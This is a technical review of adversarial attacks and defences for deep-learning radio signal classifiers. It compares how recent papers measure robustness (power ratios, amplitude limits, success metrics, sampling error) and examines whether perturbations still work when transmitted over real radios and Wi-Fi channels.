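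A dataset of attacks stores signals that have already been perturbed, so every model is tested on the same ones. A benchmark like RobustBench specifies the clean data, the attacker's budget and the attack algorithms, then computes new perturbations for each model. A dataset is enough to compare how models handle a recorded spoofing attempt, or how training methods handle a known set of poisoned data. To measure robustness to an attacker who knows the model, researchers need a benchmark that generates attacks, including adaptive attacks for defences that its standard suite can't test properly.

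For evasion attacks in software, radio researchers already have clean signals and attack algorithms. The main gap is that they haven't agreed on how to combine them or had someone else rerun the attacks on each published model, and a larger collection of perturbed signals would not fill that gap.

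## Do published robustness figures measure the same thing?

Mostly they don't. Two papers can both report accuracy under PGD with a limit of 0.1 and still differ in how strong the perturbation was, which signals they counted and what they called a success. A short calculation removes some of these differences, but many papers leave out a number required for it.

Ftaimi and Mazri (2021) wrote in *Towards Evaluating Adversarial Attacks Robustness in Wireless Communication* that researchers test attacks on wireless models under different assumptions and without a standard platform, which makes the attacks hard to compare. Seven papers from 2025 and 2026 suggest that little has changed, although they are too few to show how common each practice is.

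### Seven recent papers

Six of the seven papers present defences. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) adds a detector to a transformer, so that the network can identify a signal's modulation and also flag the signal as attacked. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence that refuses to classify a signal when all its class scores are low. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2026) represents each signal with a small set of learned codes, which should discard weak perturbations. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Dong, Wang and colleagues,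 2025) finds the positions in an attacked signal that most mislead the classifier, deletes them and retrains the classifier.

The other two defences are Liu and colleagues' denoising network and the method in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, which trains on many attacks and then adapts to a new dataset. The seventh paper, *Dual-Domain Constraints* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025), presents an attack whose perturbations keep working after an eavesdropper filters the signal.

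| Paper | Dataset and classes | SNR of test signals | Split | Test signals | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, transformer | RML2016.10a, 11 | 10 dB | Half training, half test | 1,000 | Transformer |
| Zhang and colleagues, rejection | RML2016.10a, 11 | 10 dB | Half training, half test | 5,490 | Convolutional network (VT-CNN2) |
| Dong and colleagues | RML2016.10a, 11 | Above 7 dB | 3:1:1 | Not stated | Convolutional and recurrent network |
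| Liu and colleagues | RadioML 2018.01A, 24 | 10 dB | Not stated | Not stated | Residual network |
| Wen and colleagues | HisarMod2019.1, 26 | 18 dB (trained at 10 dB and above) | 8:2:5 | About 13,000, from the split | Residual network |
| Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic | Own signals made with TorchSig, a free signal generator, 6 | "High", no figure | Not stated | Not stated | Convolutional network with residual blocks |
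| *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* | Trained on RML2016.10a, tested on RadioML 2018.01A, 7 shared classes | Whole range | Not stated | Not stated | Not specified |

The papers use several attacks besides FGSM and PGD. The fast gradient method (FGM) scales the gradient to a chosen energy instead of taking its sign. BIM repeats the FGSM step, and MIM also carries part of its earlier steps into each new one. C&W and DeepFool search for a small perturbation that changes the prediction.

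| Paper | Main attacks | Budget | Attacker's knowledge | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, transformer | FGM, PGD, BIM | PNR up to 0 dB; amplitude limit for BIM | Classifier and detector | About 10% more accurate than adversarial training under PGD at a PNR of -10 dB |
| Zhang and colleagues, rejection | Universal perturbation | PNR | Classifier and rejection rule | Almost 20% more accurate than the undefended network at a PNR of 0 dB |
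| Dong and colleagues | FGSM, BIM, PGD, C&W | Amplitude limit, 0.025 to 0.1; iterations for C&W | White-box | About 51% more accurate than the undefended network under BIM at 0.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, BIM, MIM, AutoAttack, DeepFool, C&W | Amplitude limit, 0.1 to 0.2; steps for DeepFool and C&W | White-box, unclear for the denoiser | At least 20.58% better than adversarial training under PGD, in relative terms |
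| Wen and colleagues | FGSM, PGD, C&W, own attack | PSR of -20 dB | Classifier and approximate filter | Own attack fools 90.17% after filtering, PGD 44.62% |
| Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic | FGSM, PGD | Amplitude limit, 0.05 to 0.2 | White-box | About 90% accuracy under PGD at 0.1, against 33% undefended |
| *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* | FGSM, PGD, MIM, C&W, universal | Not stated | Surrogate models only | Error rate of 39.1% after adapting with ten labelled signals per class |

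The term "white-box" does not specify what the attacker knows about the defence. Zhang and colleagues computed attacks on their transformer that aim to mislead the classifier and evade the detector at once. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic's attack formulas use only the classifier's gradient, even when a separate network cleans the signal first.

The defender's knowledge also varies between papers. Dong and colleagues' defence needs a few hundred labelled signals that have gone through the same attack as the signals it must classify. The defence in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* can use five or ten labelled signals per class from the new dataset. A real receiver might not have labelled signals of either kind.

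### Two power ratios

Sadeghi and Larsson proposed measuring a perturbation's power $P_\delta$ against the signal's power $P_s$, which gives the PSR, or against the noise's power $P_w$, which gives the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR):

$$\text{PSR} = \frac{P_\delta}{P_s}, \qquad \text{PNR} = \frac{P_\delta}{P_w}, \qquad \text{PNR}_{\text{dB}} = \text{PSR}_{\text{dB}} + \text{SNR}_{\text{dB}}.$$

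A PSR of -10 dB means the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power. At an SNR of 10 dB, it has a PNR of 0 dB. At an SNR of 18 dB, the noise is weaker, so the same perturbation has a PNR of 8 dB.

Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation more or less imperceptible if its PNR is at most 0 dB, because it is then no stronger than the noise. This threshold allows perturbations that are much stronger relative to the signal when the SNR is low. The limit is 1.6% of the signal's power at an SNR of 18 dB and ten times its power at -10 dB.

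The choice of ratio can also hide a difference between papers. Wen and colleagues' PSR of -20 dB at an SNR of 18 dB is a PNR of -2 dB. Zhang and colleagues used a PNR of 0 dB as a strong attack on their transformer, at an SNR of 10 dB, which gives a PSR of -10 dB. The two PNRs differ by only 2 dB, but relative to the signal, Zhang and colleagues' perturbation was ten times as powerful.

Both papers by Zhang's group correct for the noise already in the stored signals. Without that correction, the perturbation would be 0.4 dB too strong at an SNR of 10 dB and 3 dB too strong at 0 dB.

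Even "noise" can have two meanings in one paper. Zhang and colleagues run a second experiment with the transformer on another dataset, which has two equally strong kinds of noise. There they divide the perturbation's power by the power of only one kind, so a value of -10 dB on that scale is -13 dB relative to all the noise.

A perturbation's power also doesn't describe its shape. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a filter that kept 135 kHz of the 200 kHz band lowered the PSR of a PGD perturbation by only 1.4 dB, but the share of signals on which it fooled the classifier fell from 97.65% to 44.62%. For their own attack, which puts its power inside the signal's band, the share fell from 92.84% to 90.17%. The perturbations started at the same PSR, so two papers can report the same budget and get very different results if only one filters its signals.

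### Amplitude limits

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, Dong and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues limit how far an attack may change each I or Q value. As with RadioML, the strength of such an attack depends on the scale of the signal. If each value may change by $\varepsilon$ and the average power of an I/Q sample is $P$, then

$$\text{PSR} \le \frac{2\varepsilon^2}{P}.$$

FGSM normally reaches this bound, while PGD may stay below it. The table gives the bound for two common ways of scaling a 128-sample signal, without the small correction for noise.

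| Limit on each value | Average power of one | Energy of all 128 samples sums to one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | -29 dB | -8 dB |
| 0.05 | -23 dB | -2 dB |
| 0.1 | -17 dB | 4 dB |
| 0.2 | -11 dB | 10 dB |

A limit of 0.1 can therefore mean a perturbation with 2% of the signal's power or more than twice the signal's power. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic describe limits from 0.05 to 0.2 as ranging from "insignificant" to barely perceptible. This description is plausible if their signals have an average power of one, but they say only that the values were normalised.

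Papers that use the same dataset can still report perturbation limits on different scales. For BIM attacks on RML2016.10a, Zhang and colleagues report results for their transformer at a perturbation limit of 0.0012. Dong and colleagues' smallest limit on the same dataset is 0.025, which is about 21 times as large, or 26 dB higher in power. Neither paper gives the scale of its inputs.

If every 128-sample signal had unit energy, Zhang and colleagues' limit of 0.0012 would give a PSR of at most -34 dB, which seems too weak for the damage they report. If the sample magnitudes summed to one instead, the bound would be about -13 dB, which is more believable. Dong and colleagues' limits would be enormous on that scale, so they probably rescaled the data.

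Zhang and colleagues write that an amplitude limit can't be converted directly to a PNR, which is true before the attack runs. Once it has run, anyone who has the perturbation can measure its power, and a paper could report the measured power next to the limit.

An attack may also change the input by less than its nominal limit allows. Dong and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps of 0.001 each, starting from a random change of up to 0.3 times the limit. At a nominal limit of 0.1, PGD could change no value by more than 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04. Their BIM attack took ten steps of 0.004, so it could also change each value by at most 0.04. FGSM used the full 0.1, which made its perturbation at least 8 dB stronger than the other two. The reported accuracy gains at that limit, about 25% under FGSM, 51% under BIM and 34% under PGD, were therefore measured against attacks of different power.

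### What counts as a success

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 600 of 1,000 clean signals. An attack makes it misclassify 300 of those 600. Of the 400 signals it had already misclassified, the attack changes the predicted class to a different wrong one for 150 and to the right one for 20. All the figures below describe this same attack.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Error rate under attack | 68% |
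| Success rate on signals first classified correctly | 50% |
| Share of all signals whose predicted class changes | 47% |
| Robust accuracy | 32% |
| Loss of accuracy | 28 points |

Wen and colleagues' "fool rate" is the measure in the second row. To convert a fool rate $F$ into robust accuracy, one needs the clean accuracy $A$ and the share of signals $G$ that become correct only under attack:

$$A_{\text{robust}} = A(1-F) + G.$$

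Wen and colleagues describe their classifier as well trained but don't give its clean accuracy. If that accuracy were 90% and $G$ were negligible, a fool rate of 97.65% would leave a robust accuracy of about 2%.

*Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* reports error rates, which count signals that the network would have misclassified even without an attack. Some errors come from the change of dataset and others from the attack, but the published table doesn't separate them. The highest error rate, 85.7%, is for an untrained network and matches the rate expected from random guessing among seven classes. The next baseline is a network trained on clean signals and used without adaptation. Compared with that baseline, the error rate fell from 79.6% to 39.1%.

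Accuracy depends partly on the number of classes. Random guessing gives 17% accuracy with six classes and 4% with 24 or 26. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic's undefended six-class classifier, at 33%, was therefore only about 16 points above chance.

Robustness figures also depend on how a study counts signals that a detector flags as attacks, since those signals get no modulation label. Zhang and colleagues count a flagged attack on the transformer as a correct result. They attribute most of the transformer's robustness to detection, which flagged 68% of attacked signals under PGD at a PNR of 0 dB. This is reasonable if the receiver can ignore the signal or try another method, but a receiver that needs the modulation scheme to read the message still loses the message.

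They also define accuracy over 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked signals together. If the classifier got 85% of the clean signals right, the detector caught 68% of the attacks, and every undetected attack succeeded, the combined accuracy would be 76.5%. A reader who mistook that for robust accuracy would overrate the defence by 8.5 points, even if detection counts as a success.

Rejection also discards some clean signals. In the rejection study, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that the system rejects 10% of the clean signals it would have classified correctly. A robustness figure for such a system means little without this rejection rate.

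Liu and colleagues report relative gains, which look larger than the same gains in percentage points. Their defence's clean accuracy of 70.00% is a relative gain of 10.20% over adversarial training, so adversarial training must have reached about 63.5%, a difference of 6.5 points. Under PGD at a limit of 0.1, their defence kept 42.30% accuracy, and a relative gain of 20.58% at that accuracy would be about 7 points.

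They also report accuracy separately for each attack, although a real attacker would choose the most effective one. At the same limit and denoising setting, accuracy was 34.60% under MIM. If the attacks ran on the same signals, the share classified correctly under all of them can't be higher than that.

### How much could be chance

A test set is a sample, so the measured accuracy would change somewhat with different signals. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ independently drawn signals, the usual 95% margin of error is

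$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

An accuracy of 50% measured on 1,000 signals is uncertain by about 3.1 percentage points either way. The margin is 1.3 points with 5,490 signals and 0.9 with 13,000. It is much wider for a single modulation scheme. If 1,000 signals are spread evenly over 11 schemes, each scheme has about 91 signals and a margin of about 10 points.

Liu and colleagues don't state how many signals they tested, but their percentages suggest the number. Of the 45 accuracies they report under PGD, 43 correspond to a whole number of signals out of 3,000. Most of the accuracies under DeepFool correspond to a whole number out of 2,400 instead, so they probably used different test sets for the two attacks. With 3,000 signals, the margin of error for an accuracy of 50% is 1.8 percentage points.

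The margin of error is wider for the difference between two models' accuracies than for one model's accuracy. If two models each classify a different set of 1,000 signals with about 50% accuracy, the margin of error for the difference is about 4.4 points. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the advantage of about 10% that Zhang and colleagues report for their transformer over adversarial training, but it could explain a lead of two or three points.

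Testing both models on the same signals can give a much more precise comparison, because only the signals that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. Suppose that, out of 1,000 signals, only model A is right on 60 and only model B is right on 40. A leads by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points instead of 4.4. This calculation requires each model's result on each signal, which an average accuracy doesn't provide.

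None of these margins account for randomness in training or in the attack. In the rejection study, Zhang and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations, each from a different random set of 50 signals, and averaged the results. This reduces the effect of randomness in the attack, but not in training the network.

### Curves and single points

The ranking of two defences can change with the strength of the attack. Liu and colleagues tested nine settings of their denoiser, and the table compares two of them under BIM.

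| Limit on each value | Light denoising | Heavier denoising |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.39% | 43.62% |
| 0.1 | 34.47% | 43.20% |
| 0.15 | 29.00% | 41.77% |
| 0.2 | 24.70% | 39.23% |

Light denoising works far better without an attack, but heavier denoising works better at every attack strength tested. A paper that reported only one row could make either setting look better, depending on the row. The curves must cross at some attack strength between 0 and 0.1, but Liu and colleagues took no measurements in that range, so their results can't show which setting is better against weak attacks.

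Wu and colleagues found similar crossings between attacks on image classifiers. They recommend plotting success against perturbation size over a stated range and summarizing the plot by the area under the curve. They also recommend tuning an attack separately for each part of the range, because settings that suit a small perturbation may not suit a large one.

The area under the curve is a useful supplement, but it can hide the point where two curves cross. Joining all of Liu and colleagues' points under BIM with straight lines gives an average accuracy of about 44% for light denoising and 43% for heavier denoising over the range from 0 to 0.2, so the two settings look nearly equal. From 0.1 to 0.2, however, the averages are 30% for light denoising and 42% for heavier denoising.

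Curves also make it easier to compare results across papers. If one group reports accuracy only at a PSR of -20 dB and another only at -15 dB, readers can't tell how the two models would compare at the same PSR. If both groups publish curves over overlapping PSR ranges, readers can compare the models at any shared value, provided that both groups report power or enough information to calculate it.

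### Which results can be compared?

The closest match is between the undefended networks in Sadeghi and Larsson's original study and Zhang and colleagues' rejection study. Both groups trained the same VT-CNN2 design on half of RML2016.10a and attacked it with universal perturbations. Sadeghi and Larsson tried two algorithms for computing these perturbations. Zhang and colleagues' procedure resembles the older one, which goes through a set of signals and keeps adjusting a single perturbation until it makes the network misclassify enough of them. Their results are therefore most fairly compared with Sadeghi and Larsson's results for the older algorithm.

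At an SNR of 10 dB, Zhang and colleagues' PNR of 0 dB converts exactly to a PSR of -10 dB. Sadeghi and Larsson's own, newer algorithm cut accuracy by half at that PSR. They timed the algorithms at an SNR of 10 dB but don't state the SNR for the accuracy result. If they measured accuracy at another SNR, or across several, the budgets match less closely. The two groups also trained separate copies of the network and may have chosen different halves of the data.

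This pair can show whether two groups find the same network about equally vulnerable, but it can't be used to rank the rejection system against defences in other papers. The best evidence for that system is the comparison within its own paper, where the defended and undefended networks were tested on the same 5,490 signals, with attacks computed using full knowledge of each network. The gain of almost 20% is fair under those conditions, provided that a rejected attack counts as a success for the defence. The accuracy figure probably does count it that way, because the attack algorithm treats a rejection as a failed attack.

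Results from separate papers can't be added together either. The rejection system gained almost 20% over an undefended network against a universal perturbation at a PNR of 0 dB. The transformer with a detector was 26% more accurate than a rejection system against PGD, which tailors the perturbation to each signal, at a PNR of -10 dB. Because the attacks and PNRs differ, these figures don't imply that the transformer gains 46% over an undefended network.

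The gap between Liu and colleagues' 42.30% and Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic's 90% could come entirely from the data. Both figures are accuracies under PGD at a limit of 0.1 on signals of 1,024 samples, but one classifier chose among 24 classes at an SNR of 10 dB, and the other among six with little noise.

### What a shared dataset would fix

A shared dataset with a fixed split and a fixed list of test signals would remove the differences in classes, SNR, sample length and number of test signals. It would also fix the scale of the inputs, as long as researchers reported any rescaling. If the dataset listed the signal and noise power of each example, every group could calculate PSR and PNR the same way.

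Sharing a dataset would not be enough to make the figures comparable. Three papers take their headline results from tests on RML2016.10a with the same 11 modulation schemes, yet the results can't be ranked because the attacks and defences differ. One result is for a universal perturbation, one is for PGD with a power budget, and one is for BIM with an amplitude limit that the attack could not reach. Two of the defences can refuse or flag a signal, while the third always assigns it a modulation scheme.

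Only a shared protocol can settle these points. It would have to specify the attack's steps and starting points, where researchers measure its power, what the attacker and defender know, and how to count rejected signals and signals the classifier got wrong even without the attack. Most of this would take little extra work, since researchers already have the numbers. The predicted classes for 5,490 test signals, with and without the attack, would fit in a file of about 11 kilobytes at one byte per prediction, and readers could use them to calculate most of the success rates themselves.

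## Do results on stored samples hold over the air?

Results on stored samples usually don't hold at full strength over the air. A perturbation that works on stored samples can lose most of its effect when a separate radio transmits it, because the channel distorts it and it arrives out of sync with the signal. When one group sent such a perturbation from a real radio, it did no more damage than random noise. A version that allowed for the channel and the timing did about twice as much damage, so attacks can still work over the air despite these obstacles, though less well.

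### What happens to a transmitted perturbation

In a software test, the classifier receives exactly $x+\delta$. If a separate radio transmits $\delta$, the part that reaches the receiver is closer to

$$\delta'[n] = e^{\,j(\varphi + 2\pi n\,\Delta f/f_s)}\sum_l h[l]\,\delta[n-l-\tau],$$

where $h$ is the attacker's channel and $\tau$ is the number of samples by which the perturbation arrives late. The two radios differ in phase by $\varphi$ and in carrier frequency by $\Delta f$, and $f_s$ is the sample rate.

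The phase determines which way the perturbation pushes the classifier. If a small perturbation follows the gradient, turning it by $\varphi$ multiplies the rise in the loss by roughly $\cos\varphi$. A turn of 60 degrees halves the effect, 90 degrees removes it, and 180 degrees pushes the classifier toward the right answer. With multipath, different frequencies turn by different amounts, so parts of the perturbation can work against each other.

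An attacker farther from the receiver must transmit more power to have the same effect. If received power falls with distance to the power of 2.7, a plausible figure for cellular radio in cities, an attacker ten times as far away needs about 500 times as much power. Moving closer reduces the power needed, but it doesn't correct the signal's phase.

The receiver then processes the signal and perturbation together. Automatic gain control scales both by the same factor to fit the converter's range, so the PSR stays the same, but an amplitude limit from a software test no longer has the same meaning. Filters remove energy outside the signal's band. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, this more than halved the success rate of a PGD perturbation.

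A sender who adds the perturbation to their own signal avoids most of these problems, although noise and errors in the receiver's timing and frequency can still weaken the attack.

### The attacker's channel

*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* found in simulation that, under the same power limit, attacks that accounted for the channel reduced accuracy far more than an attack that ignored it. At a low perturbation-to-noise ratio, the attack that ignored the channel barely reduced accuracy. The classifier was the VT-CNN2 network, tested on RML2016.10a signals at an SNR of 10 dB. The attacker's simulated channel included random fading, loss over distance and obstructions, but the perturbation arrived perfectly aligned with the signal.

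Knowing the channel also helped the attacker more than knowing the signal. One universal perturbation, based on the exact channel and 40 signals collected in advance, did more damage than attacks based on the exact signal but only a statistical description of the channel. Software tests usually assume that the attacker knows the exact input and has no channel to deal with.

A perturbation fitted to one receiver's channel can fail at another, so comparing the results of several receivers could offer some defence. However, an attacker who knew both channels could design a single perturbation that fooled both classifiers, though somewhat less effectively.

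Fading also weakened the simulated attack in *Hacking the Waveform* (Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues, 2020), even though the attack took the channel into account. The target classifier, trained on RadioML 2018.01A to recognize 24 modulation schemes, was 60% accurate on clean signals. At its most effective, the attack cut accuracy to a third of that level without fading, and to half of that level with fading and a strong attacker signal.

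The group ran similar simulations on recordings of 500 Wi-Fi devices and 500 aircraft transmitters. The Wi-Fi classifier identified only 40% of signals correctly before the attack. For the ten devices it recognised best, the attack cut accuracy from 70% to 20% in some cases. A contract prevented the group from releasing either set of recordings, so others can repeat only the modulation part of the study.

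### Timing and frequency errors

Even a sender who adds the perturbation to their own signal can't control where the eavesdropper's software cuts that signal into blocks. Flowers and colleagues simulated this with an FGSM perturbation that had about 6% of the signal's power. When the cut moved by four samples, the eavesdropper's accuracy rose by 20%. Moving it by more than eight samples made little further difference.

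Small frequency errors also helped the eavesdropper. An error of 0.1% of the sample rate, which rotates the phase by 46 degrees over a block of 128 samples, made its accuracy on attacked signals about 10% higher than with no error. Its accuracy on clean signals hardly changed, because the network had trained on errors up to ten times as large.

Timing is harder to get right when the perturbation comes from a separate radio. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), a different group from the one behind the transformer and rejection defences, also studied this problem in simulation in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*. They shifted FGSM perturbations relative to RML2016.10a signals at the highest SNR. The attack weakened most over the first few samples of shift, and its effect levelled off beyond ten samples. By then, a weak perturbation did about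 as little harm as random noise of the same power. Stronger perturbations lost less of their effect.

In both studies, the damage levels off at a shift of about eight samples, probably because RML2016.10a has eight samples per symbol. A shift that large moves the perturbation onto a different symbol, and moving it further changes little.

Tolerance to shifts varies between signals. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks to distinguish Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals in blocks of 512 samples. Shifting the attack by one sample weakened it considerably, and larger shifts weakened it further, up to about 100 samples. The shifted attack still did more harm than equally strong noise. An attack with 300 of its 512 samples missing also did more harm than such noise, so an attacker doesn't have to transmit all the time.

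Their results on channel noise are harder to apply to real receivers because they added separate noise for the link between the attacker and the receiver. When that noise was as strong as the legitimate signal, accuracy fell to about 20% at a PNR of -5 dB, but the noise alone lowered the protocol classifier's accuracy to around 70%. In a real receiver, much of the noise comes from the receiver's own electronics and is present whether or not anyone attacks. A poor link from the attacker would weaken the attacker's signal without adding this much noise to the legitimate one.

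### Can the receiver still read the message?

A sender who wants to hide a signal's modulation from an eavesdropper gains nothing if the intended receiver can't read the message. A hostile attacker may also want to leave the message intact, because a receiver that notices interference can change frequency. Flowers and colleagues therefore measured bit errors at the intended receiver as well as the eavesdropper's accuracy in identifying the modulation.

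The extra transmit power the attack required depended on the modulation scheme. With BPSK, the simplest scheme tested, a perturbation with 16% of the signal's power meant the sender had to raise the SNR by about 2 dB to keep the error rate normal. An eavesdropper with an SNR of 10 dB still identified the scheme 20% of the time. Reducing the eavesdropper's accuracy to zero required a perturbation with 40% of the signal's power and about 4 dB of extra SNR, or 2.5 times the transmit power. With QPSK, the sender also needed 4 dB more, and the eavesdropper's accuracy fell below 20%.

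Denser schemes tolerate less distortion because their symbols lie closer together. With 8PSK, which uses eight phases, perturbations with 16% or more of the signal's power caused bit errors even without noise. With 16-QAM, a perturbation with 40% of the signal's power corrupted about 16% of the bits, and one as strong as the signal corrupted about 25%. At those strengths, the attack often hurt the friendly receiver more than the eavesdropper. For the same bit error rate, the eavesdropper was less accurate when ordinary noise caused the errors than when the perturbation did.

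A software test that reports only the classifier's accuracy would count these 16-QAM attacks as successes. That is reasonable if the attacker only wants to disrupt the classifier, but if the message must also remain readable, the strongest attacks on 16-QAM fail.

The error rates are for raw bits. Many real systems add error-correcting codes, which could correct some of these errors but would lower the data rate. All these results come from simulations in which the receiver was perfectly synchronised, so error rates may be higher in practice.

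### Tests with real radios

Restuccia and colleagues tested an impersonation attack on a network that identified five nominally identical software-defined radios. The radios sent the same Wi-Fi signal in an office of about 200 square metres, with antennas hanging from the ceiling. The researchers then used five other radios to try to impersonate the legitimate ones.

| What the impostor transmitted | Share classified as the intended device |
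|---|---|
| Its own unmodified signal | 20% |
| A recording of the legitimate device | 30% |
| A signal altered by a trained filter, moderate limit | 79% |
| A signal altered by a trained filter, loose limit | 97% |

The first result matches random guessing among five devices. Replaying a recording did little better, even though the samples came from the right device. The recording included the effects of the eavesdropper's channel and receiver, and the impostor's hardware and channel added more. Someone who tested only replay would have concluded that the system was fairly safe.

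The attack achieved its 97% result against a classifier that identified the legitimate radios only 59% of the time, so the classifier recognised the impostors' imitations more reliably than the real devices. A classifier that poor would be of little use for security, and the attack might do worse against a better one. The attacker could also see the classifier's output for each signal, which a wireless attacker usually can't.

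In these tests the impostor transmitted alone, so it didn't have to align its signal with anyone else's. Restuccia and colleagues showed that the attack moved the I/Q samples only slightly, but they didn't report a bit error rate for the testbed. They promised to share the testbed recordings once a journal accepted the paper.

In *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the harder case, in which the perturbation has to combine with another device's transmission. Their attack, RAFA, uses a single antenna and doesn't synchronise with the other radios. Its main target was FIRE, a system that predicts the channel from a base station to a phone from measurements of the channel in the opposite direction. The base station uses the prediction to aim its signal.

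A commercial Wi-Fi router with four antennas served as the base station, and software-defined radios served as the client and the attacker. The client moved among 16 positions in a cluttered 10-by-7-metre laboratory. At each position, the group ran five rounds comparing RAFA with an ordinary universal perturbation and with random noise, all under the same size limit. They collected 8,000 channel estimates per position for each method.

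FIRE's predictions had an SNR of about 17.8 dB without an attack. RAFA lowered this by 4.06 dB on average at less than 5% of the client's power. Liu and colleagues calculate that the client's data rate would fall by about 27%. The ordinary universal perturbation targeted the same model but ignored the channel and timing. It lowered the SNR by a little under 2 dB, slightly less than random noise did.

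This comparison is the best evidence here on whether software attacks still work when transmitted, because all three methods used the same radios in the same room. But it covers only one model, one laboratory and one attacker position. The attacker and router also stayed still, which kept the channel between them fairly stable. RAFA took 13 seconds on average to compute a perturbation, so if the attacker were moving, the channel might change before the perturbation was ready.

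The group then removed parts of RAFA to see which mattered. Removing knowledge of the attacker's channel reduced the damage to FIRE by 59.5%, whereas ignoring the timing reduced it by only 7.5%. Ignoring the timing probably had a small effect because FIRE already corrects some timing and frequency errors before passing the data to its network.

The order was reversed for DLoc, which locates a device using four routers with 16 antennas in total. Ignoring the timing reduced the attack's effect by 73.4%, because the perturbation reaches each router at a different moment. But this test used recorded channels and simulated the attack. RAFA raised the median location error from 1.04 metres to about 1.75, while the other two methods added less than 10 centimetres.

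Another simulation estimates how much an attacker gains from knowing the exact input, as software tests usually assume. With a size limit of 30%, an attack with this knowledge lowered the SNR of FIRE's predictions by 10.97 dB, compared with 7.77 dB for RAFA. Both attacks accounted for the channel and timing, so the difference comes only from knowing the input. The 4.06 dB drop over the air was for a limit of 20%, so comparing it with either figure would exaggerate how much of the attack's effect is lost in transmission.

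Other 2025 tests with real radios extend the evidence to more tasks. Li and colleagues attacked a modulation classifier, another group attacked a drone detector, and *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* describes an impersonation attack.

### Wi-Fi sensing under physical constraints

Researchers can restrict a software attack to changes that a radio channel could plausibly cause, instead of transmitting the attack. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes did this for Wi-Fi sensing, in the broadest such comparison described here. They trained five types of neural network on four public datasets, two for recognising activities and two for identifying people.

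The NTU-Fi datasets come from a controlled laboratory and contain 1,200 recordings of six activities and 840 recordings of 14 people. The CSI-Bench datasets come from ordinary commercial devices in homes and offices and contain 22,636 recordings of five activities and 11,485 recordings of five people. Most of the networks did well on clean data, though two scored only 77% and 82% on CSI-Bench activities.

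The attacker changed the channel state information after the receiver computed it and before the network used it. The unconstrained attack could change each value independently, up to a limit on total energy. The constrained attack also had to vary smoothly over time and across neighbouring frequencies, and to follow the correlations between antennas. A further penalty kept the altered data statistically close to the original.

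The table gives the average attack success rate, in percent, followed by the standard deviation. The white-box and transfer results are averages over PSRs of -40, -20, -10 and -5 dB. The universal perturbations all had a PSR of -10 dB.

| Attack | Activities, NTU-Fi | Activities, CSI-Bench | People, NTU-Fi | People, CSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, unconstrained | 53.5 ± 44.6 | 75.4 ± 35.3 | 8.2 ± 20.7 | 2.2 ± 6.6 |
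| White-box, constrained | 27.1 ± 28.3 | 19.3 ± 22.8 | 7.0 ± 19.6 | 5.4 ± 11.7 |
| Transfer, unconstrained | 8.8 ± 10.3 | 14.4 ± 16.9 | 0.8 ± 2.4 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Transfer, constrained | 3.5 ± 5.2 | 5.0 ± 8.0 | 0.8 ± 2.3 | 0.1 ± 0.2 |
| Universal, unconstrained | 59.1 ± 26.9 | 72.3 ± 23.8 | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 10.9 ± 10.8 |
| Universal, constrained | 30.3 ± 11.2 | 20.5 ± 15.8 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |

For activity recognition, the constraints cut white-box success by about half on NTU-Fi and by three quarters on CSI-Bench. Success fell by similar proportions for transfer attacks and universal perturbations. The constraints also made attacks slower to compute. Against one network on CSI-Bench, the time per recording rose from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds while success fell from 98.4% to 30.3%.

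The standard deviations are large because each average mixes very different networks and attack strengths. On NTU-Fi activities, white-box attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time against the simplest network and 60.6% against a transformer. On CSI-Bench activities, average success rose from 13.2% at the weakest setting to 69.4% at the strongest. Universal perturbations appear to beat white-box attacks on NTU-Fi because the white-box average includes much weaker perturbations.

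Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that models that identify people are inherently more resistant to attack than models that recognize activities. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the attacker had different goals. Any wrong answer counted as a success against the activity models, but the attack on the identification models had to produce a particular wrong identity, which is usually harder. An untargeted attack on the identification models would show whether they are more resistant.

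The same difference affects their tests of defences. After adversarial training, the identification models on NTU-Fi had an average accuracy of 95.8% on clean data and 99.9% under attack. Accuracy under attack can't normally exceed clean accuracy, since an attacker can always leave the data unchanged. The 99.9% is probably the share of attacks that failed to produce the chosen person. The activity models had much lower accuracy under attack, at 36.3% on NTU-Fi and 9.0% on CSI-Bench.

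Another result suggests that the attacks were imperfect. On CSI-Bench identification, the white-box success rate rose from 2.2% to 5.4% under the constraints. Any perturbation that satisfies the constraints also satisfies the looser limit, so a perfect unconstrained search would succeed at least as often. The unconstrained search must have missed some successful perturbations.

The constraints may also have weakened the search on the activity models, which could explain some of the fall from 75.4% to 19.3%. The software smooths the perturbation again after every step, and repeated smoothing can remove detail that a real channel would let through.

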